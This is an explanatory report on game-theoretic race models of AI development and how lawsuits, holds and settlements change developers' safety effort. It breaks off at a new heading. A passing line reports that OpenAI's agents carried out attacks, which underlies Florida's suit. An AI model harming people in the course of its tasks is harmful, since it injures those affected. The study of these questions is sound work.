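Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.6 scores 0.9, so it would lose to a weaker team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.2, which scores 1.0.

The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.6, there is a 40 percent chance of disaster, which is equally bad for every team. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk.

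A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects the winner to take nearly all the customers would have high enmity towards any competitor, even one it doesn't dislike.

### Why safety equals the lead divided by enmity

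Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader chooses a safety level *s*, and the follower can either accept defeat or cut its own safety far enough to win.

If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader avoids disaster with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. To win, the follower must make up the difference in capability, so its safety has to be lower than the leader's by slightly more than *D*. Its expected payoff from winning is therefore just under *s* − *D*. The follower is indifferent between the two when

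*s*(1 − *e*) = *s* − *D*, which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is above 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would gain by undercutting it. A lower level would increase the risk of disaster with no benefit to the leader, since it was already winning.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They suggest that real teams might reach this outcome gradually, with each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and get the same formula when they take it out. They also find that the follower's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's.

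With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the follower chooses 0.3. The leader's score is then barely higher than the follower's, so the leader wins.

The formula specifies how much safety a lead allows. At an enmity of 1, the leader trades exactly its lead for safety and the follower takes no precautions. At lower enmity, the leader can trade more than its lead because the follower also takes some precautions.

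### What friction does to the winner's safety

In the examples below, which are not in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, a lawsuit or a government hold reduces capability before the teams choose their safety levels. The leader starts 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5.

| Capability the original leader loses | Who is ahead afterwards | Margin | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
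| 0 | Original leader | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | Original leader | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | Rival | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | Rival | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | Rival | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Losing a small part of the lead makes the winner less careful, as the critics expect. Suppose that going from no safety to full safety takes ten months. The leader then starts three months ahead and does six months of safety work. A one-month hold reduces that to four, so each month of delay removes two months of safety work.

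If the leader loses more than 0.3, the rival moves ahead, and safety recovers as the rival's lead grows. But the winner is more careful than the winner was at the start only if the original leader loses more than 0.6, twice its lead. Friction that severe would effectively remove the leader from the race.

Even removing the leader may not improve safety if there is a third team. Suppose the three teams' capabilities are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.15. If a court order removes the first team, the second leads the third by only 0.05, and safety falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The close race between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI looks more like this example than like a race between two teams.

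Friction on the follower has the opposite effect. If the follower loses 0.1, the lead grows to 0.4 and safety rises to 0.8. In this model, Florida's suit against OpenAI would make AI more dangerous if OpenAI were narrowly ahead, and safer if OpenAI were second with no other developer close behind it.

If both teams lose the same amount of capability, the lead stays at 0.3, and the winner's AI arrives later but is no safer. A rule that took the same percentage from each team would shrink the lead by that percentage. If both teams lost a fifth of their capability, teams at 1.5 and 1.2 would fall to 1.2 and 0.96. The lead would shrink to 0.24, and safety would drop from 0.6 to 0.48.

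Unexpected friction is worse than friction the teams see coming. Suppose the teams have already chosen safety levels of 0.6 and 0.3 when a surprise injunction cuts the leader's margin by 0.1. The follower then wins with its safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If both teams had known about the injunction in advance, the chance would have been 60 percent.

The threat of damages, by contrast, makes a disaster more expensive for the company that causes it. Suppose causing a disaster costs a company an extra 0.2. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.8 without being undercut. The follower gets 0.4 by accepting defeat. If it wins with safety of about 0.5, it has equal chances of gaining 1 and losing 0.2, which is also worth 0.4 on average.

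If a lawsuit reduces the leader's capability by 0.1 and makes both companies expect that extra penalty of 0.2, the leader's safety is about 0.63, slightly higher than without the suit. So a suit that narrows the leader's margin does not have to reduce safety, even in a model built around that margin. But the penalty works only if a functioning court and a company that can pay survive the disaster.

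### Information, enmity and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also consider one version in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows even that. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk of disaster falls as µ rises. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

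| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, since a team that can't tell whether it is ahead gains less from taking a risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weaker still. If the teams know one another's capabilities too, a strong leader will also take risks whenever a strong rival is close behind. Even so, this can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when both µ and enmity are low.

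This matters for litigation because discovery can reveal how advanced a company's unreleased models are. A developer that assumed it had a large lead might learn from court documents that it had almost none. The documents could also show a struggling rival that it had no chance, which would make it less willing to take risks.

Higher enmity always makes the race more dangerous. With a lead of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.4, the same drop that losing 0.1 in capability would cause. A bitter fight such as Musk's with OpenAI might therefore reduce safety even if it delayed nobody, though his company and OpenAI were already on bad terms.

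Companies can lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by each company to donate part of its profits if it wins. Suppose every company promises half, and regards money going to good causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula then reduces an enmity of 0.5 to about 0.31, which would raise the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.96. A legal settlement that made companies share their future profits could have a similar effect, but settlements so far have only paid for past copying.

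Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if every team knows all the teams' capabilities or none of them. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger because a weak team becomes less likely to win. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

Once all the companies know each other's capabilities, safety in the model depends only on the gap between first and second. Closing a company like ROSS, which was nowhere near the front, would therefore not affect safety, even though lawsuits that drive small companies out of business might seem to make the race safer in most cases.

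### The role of luck

The most alarming result in the friction table is for a tie, where both teams abandon safety completely and disaster is certain. That result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. If a tiny advantage decides the race, each team has a reason to keep spending less on safety than the other.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the weaker team sometimes wins. The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. In a race between two teams, a team that is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. If *m* is 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time.

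Solving their model with an *m* of 6 and an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of about 0.67 for two tied teams, instead of zero. A leader with a capability advantage of 0.3 chooses about 0.85. A smaller lead still reduces safety, but losing the whole 0.3 lead lowers the leader's safety level by about 0.18 when luck matters this much, and by 0.6 when luck doesn't matter.

AI research involves a lot of luck, and the top position has changed hands several times in 2026, so the gentler version seems closer to the truth. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that races may become more decisive near the end, as researchers grow more certain about what will work. If so, the same legal friction would be more dangerous late in the race than early on.

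Luck also affects whether secrecy is safer. In one set of high-enmity simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was below that.

### Disasters caused by the losers

In the original model, a losing team can't cause a disaster. Real developers that fall behind keep using their AI systems, so an injunction that knocks a company out of first place does not remove the danger its systems pose.

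When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter as well as the winner's, the race becomes more dangerous. Each team's precautions still hurt its chances of winning just as much, but they control only part of the risk, so it takes fewer of them. In the version where neither team knows any capabilities, if both teams' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.5, each team chooses three quarters of the safety it would choose if only the winner's mattered, unless it would have chosen full safety in that case.

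A rival that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race between countries in which the follower may use a risky technology before understanding it. If the two are very hostile to each other and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are less hostile, or the follower is weak, it waits. Slowing the leader could therefore make a hostile and fairly capable follower more careful, which is the opposite of what *D*/*e* predicts.

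### More than one prize

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single prize. AI companies release many models and earn money from each, so a company that loses one round can stay in business and win the next.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race with a small reward for each of many rounds and a large one for finishing first. Unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. Developers tend to copy whichever behaviour brings the largest rewards. Safe behaviour is more attractive when the finish is far away, because of the steady rewards along the way. When the finish is close, speed matters most, and unsafe developers take over unless a setback is very likely.

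Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the finish is close. If the chance of a setback is above 33 percent, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but without regulation safe behaviour spreads only above 78 percent. Rules help between those two figures. Below 33 percent, they would slow useful work for too little benefit.

For a company that expects years of further releases, losing a few weeks to a lawsuit is a minor setback and a poor reason to abandon testing. But a company that believes AI will soon take over AI research may think the race is nearly over, and could respond to the same lawsuit by cutting back on testing, much as Armstrong and colleagues predict.

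### The price of safety and the value of time

In the race model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Real precautions vary in how much they slow a company down. A company may be able to run a valuable test overnight, while a full investigation of an AI model's goals could take months. Some safety work also improves the product, and then it doesn't slow the company at all.

Legal friction can also change how much of its lead a developer gives up for safety, since the developer can test a finished model with little extra delay while a government holds up its release. The race model includes only the lead that the holdup takes from the leader.

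Time has no value in the model either. Teams choose their safety levels once and learn nothing by waiting, so an equal delay for everyone changes only when the race ends. This assumption is hard to accept if researchers are still discovering how to control AI. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the level of capability that counts as safe rises over time. If either is right, a delay that leaves every lead unchanged can still make the winner's AI safer.

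## Race models in which rivals respond to a slowed developer

When a court delays one AI developer, its rivals may speed up to take the lead, or they may feel safer and slow down. Three economic models published in 2026 predict different responses because they make different assumptions about how dangerous the technology is and how much a company gains by being first. In two of them, a delay that shrinks the leader's margin can still make the race safer, because safety research continues during the delay.

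None of these papers deals with lawsuits. The examples below extend their equations to holds, injunctions and settlements.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh describe two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research sets a capability threshold that rises steadily at a fraction *g* of that top speed. Once the leader's capabilities exceed the threshold, but not before, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

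A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. A firm paces if it advances only as fast as the threshold. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one paces, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress reduces its profits by the same amount whether or not it paces.

Whether pacing can last depends on how these two losses compare with the "effective hazard". The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk.

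| Effective hazard | What can last | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

An outcome can last if neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still race because each expects the other to.

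Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range. The leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly on the threshold, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader races, its expected future profits are worth 0.3448 times its present rate of profit. If it slows to the threshold's pace instead, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and there is no risk of disaster during that time. But if the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In that case, slowing is worth 0.3396 by the same measure, so the leader does better to race from the start.

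The difference is only about 1.5 percent. If the follower would pace after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 to the leader, more than racing. So the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do once it catches up.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, cites two executives who described the same problem at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both favoured slowing down if every competitor did, but Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

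Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with the leader's distance above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the dangers later in a race. Litigation could therefore make pacing harder to sustain, since a company that thinks a court may shut it down in two years has less reason to care about profits after that and would behave like an impatient firm.

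### Holding up the leader when safety keeps improving

Suppose capability is measured in months of full-speed work, and the danger threshold rises by half a month each month. The leader is at the threshold, four months ahead of its rival, and both are working at full speed. A court then stops the leader for two months. When the leader resumes, the threshold is one month above it, and it needs two more months to overtake the threshold. The danger therefore begins four months later, but the leader's lead over its rival has fallen from four months to two.

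In general, a hold of *h* months postpones the danger by *h*/(1 − *g*) months if the hold is no longer than the lead. In this example, a hold on the leader can postpone the danger by at most eight months.

A smaller lead can also make the leader more willing to wait for its rival. Suppose the follower will pace once it catches up. With the numbers from Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that is 0.4 ahead gets about 0.339 by waiting and 0.345 by racing, so it races. If it is 0.2 ahead, waiting takes half as long and is worth about 0.353, so it waits. A lawsuit that halved the lead would therefore make the leader stop racing, which is the opposite of what critics of legal friction expect. But if the follower will race regardless, the leader races with either lead.

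Stopping one firm permanently could be much worse for safety than a short hold. In the middle range, each firm has a reason to pace because its rival can respond to racing by racing too. If a court permanently stopped one firm, the other would no longer face that threat. It would weigh the danger only against the profit growth it would lose by pacing, (1 − *g*)α. This is the upper cutoff, so the firm would race throughout the middle range. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the example's other numbers, racing is worth 0.526 to the free firm and pacing is worth 0.5.

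*Racing to Ruin* fits permanent injunctions better, because firms in that model can't restart after stopping. In the model, only developing stronger technology is dangerous, so stopping ends the danger. Once the risk is high enough, a firm whose rival has stopped will want to stop too. Below that level, stopping one firm merely leaves the market to the other.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, since neither can count on a prompt response to its own stop. A court order helps here because every rival can read about it the same day. But an appeal could lift the order, so rivals might not treat it as permanent.

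Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also keep both firms racing if they only partly trust each other, with each suspecting that the other might never stop. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can risk waiting for confirmation, but if both wait, neither stops. Making detection even faster can solve this problem. With very little trust, though, the firms race until disaster however good the monitoring is.

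### Capabilities that rivals can't see

A company may have a stronger model internally than the one it sells. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each model stays hidden for a fixed lag *L* and earns profits and creates risk only once the firm releases it.

If both firms have been pacing, the lag lets one cheat by racing in secret and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the other notices. The other can then race too, but it can't close the gap. A longer lag increases the gain from cheating, so in the middle range pacing holds only if the lag is short enough, while above the upper cutoff it holds for any lag.

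With the example's profit numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time. Pacing would still be possible with a lag of 0.5, but if a government review lengthened the lag to 0.7, each firm would do better by racing in secret.

A hold that delays only release could therefore undermine restraint, provided it hides the developer's progress from rivals. But rivals can still learn something during some holds. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day it gave the model to approved customers, so its competitors at least knew the model existed. If officials published their test results during a review, rivals might learn more than they would have without the review. A secret review is more worrying, particularly if the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime.

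Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't directly cover a targeted hold, because it gives both firms the same lag and a targeted hold lengthens the lag for only one. The held firm could hide its progress for longer, but it would also wait longer to profit from any secret advance. The equations don't show which effect would be stronger.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps by embedding evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models. This supports the first step of Amodei's plan. Such a commitment works only if the evaluators can tell competitors what they find, or at least confirm that a company is keeping to the agreed pace.

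### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. In the model, three equal labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

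Gan's central measure is the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard when a lab slows its research. In symbols it is

*V* = *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*),

where *x* is the research share, *H*′ is the hazard that slightly more research adds, and τ is the time it saves. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). When all three labs spend half their computing power on research, a month is worth 8.3 percent, so a month's delay for everyone lowers *H* by about 0.083. That would cut a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

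A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least the "racing hurdle". With *N* labs the hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. It comes to 8.3 percent in Gan's main scenario:

- 0.25 points come from preferring profits sooner.
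- 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

If labs choose a pace together, a month needs to be worth only 0.25 percent. Some lab will win the prize at any speed they share, so the group gains nothing by racing for it.

In the model, racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. That rule would leave only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which is close to a pause. A common rule limited to a delay of one year would still reduce the risk to 47 percent.

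These benefits come from safety research done during the delay. A slower lab learns more about safety before it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, and Gan assumes a model can be dangerous for as long as a lab has it. If safety knowledge stopped growing, a month of delay would have negative value at every research share in Gan's scenario. A court order that stopped safety work along with capability research could therefore make things worse.

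### Slowing one lab out of three

Cutting a lab's research share from 50 to 25 percent delays it by only 4.1 months, partly because research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used.

Suppose a court imposed that cut on one lab for the whole takeoff period, which would be far harsher than any order so far. The lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to about 27 percent. If its rivals kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent. If the same cut applied to all three labs, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 66 percent.

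Gan calculates what happens under stricter limits, allowing the other two labs to respond.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk, one lab restrained | Catastrophe risk, same limit for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no limit) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Restraining one lab achieves 27 to 30 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. This is a substantial benefit, though much less than campaigners might hope for. The rivals also slow down a little in every case.

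When a lab falls behind, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But their odds of winning can also become more sensitive to speed, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that if one of several equal labs slows slightly, the others slow down too when the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up when the prize is smaller than that.

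With three labs, the dividing line is a prize of 3 times that amount. Gan's main scenario uses exactly that prize, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' pace. The dividing line rises to 8 times that amount with four labs and 15 times with five. If Meta and Musk's xAI are close enough to compete for the prize, a suit against Google, Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore more likely to make the others speed up.

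In Gan's model, removing a lab from the race would help more than mildly restricting it. A race between two labs takes 27.7 months and has a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, removing the leader can be disastrous if the next two teams are nearly tied. Gan's labs start equal, so the model can't show how the effect of removing a lab depends on which lab was ahead. It also assumes that, for any pace that all the labs share, the total danger doesn't depend on how many labs there are.

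A hold on release could have the opposite effect from a limit on research. Racing labs in Gan's scenario use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers. If a lab couldn't release its models and moved all of that computing power to research, it would finish in 14.6 months instead of 18. A real company would need the customers' money to keep buying chips, but Gan leaves that revenue out.

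An order requiring every lab to publish its capability findings immediately could slow the labs. None could then get ahead, so all would choose the same pace as under the common rule. An order that bound only one lab, like the 1956 Bell settlement that made one company share its patents, would not be enough, because the other labs could still win by keeping their own discoveries secret.

### The White House accord and Gan's assumptions

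Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race. The accord's audits don't limit research, so each lab still gains as much from finishing early.

The audits could make development safer by increasing safety effort, but racing would undo part of the gain. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing labs would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule. Safety laws that don't limit speed, including the accord if Congress made it binding, would have the same problem.

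All these percentages depend on Gan's starting assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence that real labs race that hard.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a month at the racing pace is worth only 1.7 percent. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to about 4 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the assumed research share no longer fits the model, because labs would want to go faster even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not for a full-speed takeoff.

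The assumed share also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, which is realistic given that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. If the contest were the same but takeoff lasted nine months, racing labs would put everything into research except the 5 percent for safety. Comparing the restraint of one lab with the restraint of all labs is probably more useful than any single probability.

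### Settlements, legal costs and liability

Lawsuits often take money from a company without restricting its research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people can. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, AGI always arrives later when each firm has fewer resources.

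The effect of extra resources on the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives changes direction at a critical number of firms. Below that number, a firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI. Above it, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers then have enough for both safety and speed.

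Legal costs that drained every firm's resources would therefore delay AGI, and would make it more dangerous if there were few firms but safer if there were many. A ruling that made every developer pay for training data would be a fairly good example of such a cost. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is a weaker example because it took money from only one firm. It was also too small relative to Anthropic's later revenue to have a large effect on AGI's timing or safety.

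It is hard to tell which side of the critical number the real industry is on. Dziuda explains why firms might race towards something they expect to be harmful. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." AI executives who warn of catastrophe while building faster could be in that position, but they would behave the same way if they thought the likely benefits outweighed the danger.

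Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competition makes firms shift resources from safety to speed. Litigation that drove some firms out could shift resources back to safety, especially if the remaining firms got the departing firms' chips and researchers.

If one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. A court-enforced settlement could provide that commitment, because the company couldn't abandon it as easily as Anthropic abandoned its earlier pledge to pause. The settlement would have to require safety work, though, since paying authors doesn't commit a company to anything about its next model.

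Liability for future harm works differently from payments for past copying. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which firms deploy dangerous AI even when they expect to lose by it, because a rival would otherwise deploy first. In this model, well-designed private liability can deter them in advance by making unsafe deployment more expensive.

The Fudenberg and Koh model can show a similar effect. Suppose a liability rule for both firms made damages grow with capability, so that α fell from 2 to 1.5 while β stayed at 1 and *g* at ½. The upper cutoff would drop from 1 to 0.75. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms could no longer race indefinitely, even though the rule had delayed neither of them. A fixed payment for past conduct would leave α unchanged.

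### When the slowed developer is the careless one

Lawsuits don't always target the most dangerous developer. This matters in the model by Han and colleagues, where rules help near the end of the race only if carelessness carries a moderate risk.

Regulation helps in a wider range of cases when there are more developers, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners and win. If the finish is far away, developers may be more cautious than is good for society, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging some risk-taking.

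Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, extend the model by letting careful developers give up some of their own speed to slow down careless ones. This punishment reduces unsafe behaviour in the range where regulation is useful, especially if the careful developer loses little speed. Even if the careful developer loses a lot, punishment can work if it stops the careless developer completely. Where the risk is low, however, effective punishment that barely slows the careful developer suppresses too much innovation. Rewarding careful developers with extra speed avoids this, so the researchers think rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown.

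These results assume that a careful developer punishes a careless one. Han and colleagues note that a company might also interfere with a competitor simply to get ahead, but they leave that case out. Musk owns a rival AI company, so the model's good results may not apply to his suit against OpenAI. Copyright holders sue developers over what they copied, which may have little to do with how dangerous the developers' models are. Florida's case is closer to the model because it relies on attacks that OpenAI's agents carried out.

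*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of AI development and regulation assume a winner-takes-all race. It adds that institutions and markets could instead favour cooperation, for example through shared safety tests.

### The models side by side

The table applies each model to three kinds of legal friction. Its entries on lawsuits go beyond what the economists wrote and hold only under each model's assumptions.

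| Model | One firm slowed | All firms slowed | Resources drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A short hold postpones the danger, up to a limit set by the lead. A permanent stop makes the other firm race unless the hazard is above the upper cutoff. | Postpones the danger without that limit | Depends on the type of cost: damages that grow with capability favour pacing, while fear of closure can favour racing |
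| Gan | Achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction from a strict common rule. Rivals may slow down or speed up. | Cuts risk from 75 to 47 percent with a year's delay, and to 6 percent with the strictest rule | Losing half its chips delays a lab by about four months. Safety learning continues, because it depends on the share of chips and not the total. |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals slow down if the firm is credibly committed to safety | Less pressure to give up safety for speed | AGI arrives later, with more risk if there are few firms and less if there are many |
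| Han and colleagues | Helps if the firm is careless and the risk is moderate. Holds back useful work if the risk is low. | Little change if careful and careless firms slow by the same proportion | Not in the model |

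## Do developers cut or raise safety effort when they are delayed or overtaken?

AI companies have shortened safety tests under competitive pressure and added protections after lawsuits. But no frontier developer is publicly known to have cut safety work because of a delay caused by a lawsuit or government hold. The two developers that the US government delayed in June 2026 did slightly more safety work while they waited.

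### An experiment with a two-player race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize.

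A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent cap had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and that their general appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent cap after seeing the early results, and participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often under it.

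The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the table, a positive coefficient means more Unsafe play, and *p* is the probability of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.

| What happened before the choice | Main regression | Main regression, adding the first-round choice | Preregistered type of regression |
|---|---|---|---|
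| Rival chose Unsafe | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead, if both had just chosen Safe | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| Added to the row above if the participant had just chosen Unsafe | 0.448 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) | 0.350 (*p* = 0.083) |

The strongest result is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival's last move was Unsafe. The coefficient of 0.607 means that a participant with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe would do so about 65 percent of the time after the rival did.

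The evidence on position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being a step ahead lowers the same even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 percent, but only for participants who had just chosen Safe against a rival who had also chosen Safe. For those who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply slightly more Unsafe play when ahead. A simpler regression that ignores these differences also finds slightly more Unsafe play when ahead, though that result could easily be due to chance.

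The game's rules may also explain part of the effect of falling behind. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so participants who expected to lose had little reason to play safely. A real developer in second place, however, can still cause an accident and owe damages for it.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and don't show that one move caused the next. Every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with less competition. Participants fell behind through their own choices and their rival's, whereas a court order would set a company back from outside. An experiment that set randomly chosen leaders back two steps would be a much closer test of legal setbacks.

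### Language models as players

In a later version of the game, language models replaced the human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

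The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the humans sometimes did, but the pattern reversed when its instructions described an executive with a high tolerance for risk.

| GPT-5-nano's instructions | Unsafe choices when leading | In the middle | In last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description of the executive | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
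| High tolerance for risk | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

These results may reflect the wording of the prompts more than any strategy. In a test by Pham and colleagues, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the game's rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. The study is therefore poor evidence about how executives behave. The findings would matter more if companies let AI systems decide when to launch a product, since one sentence in the instructions could change how a system reacted to falling behind.

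### When competition shortened testing

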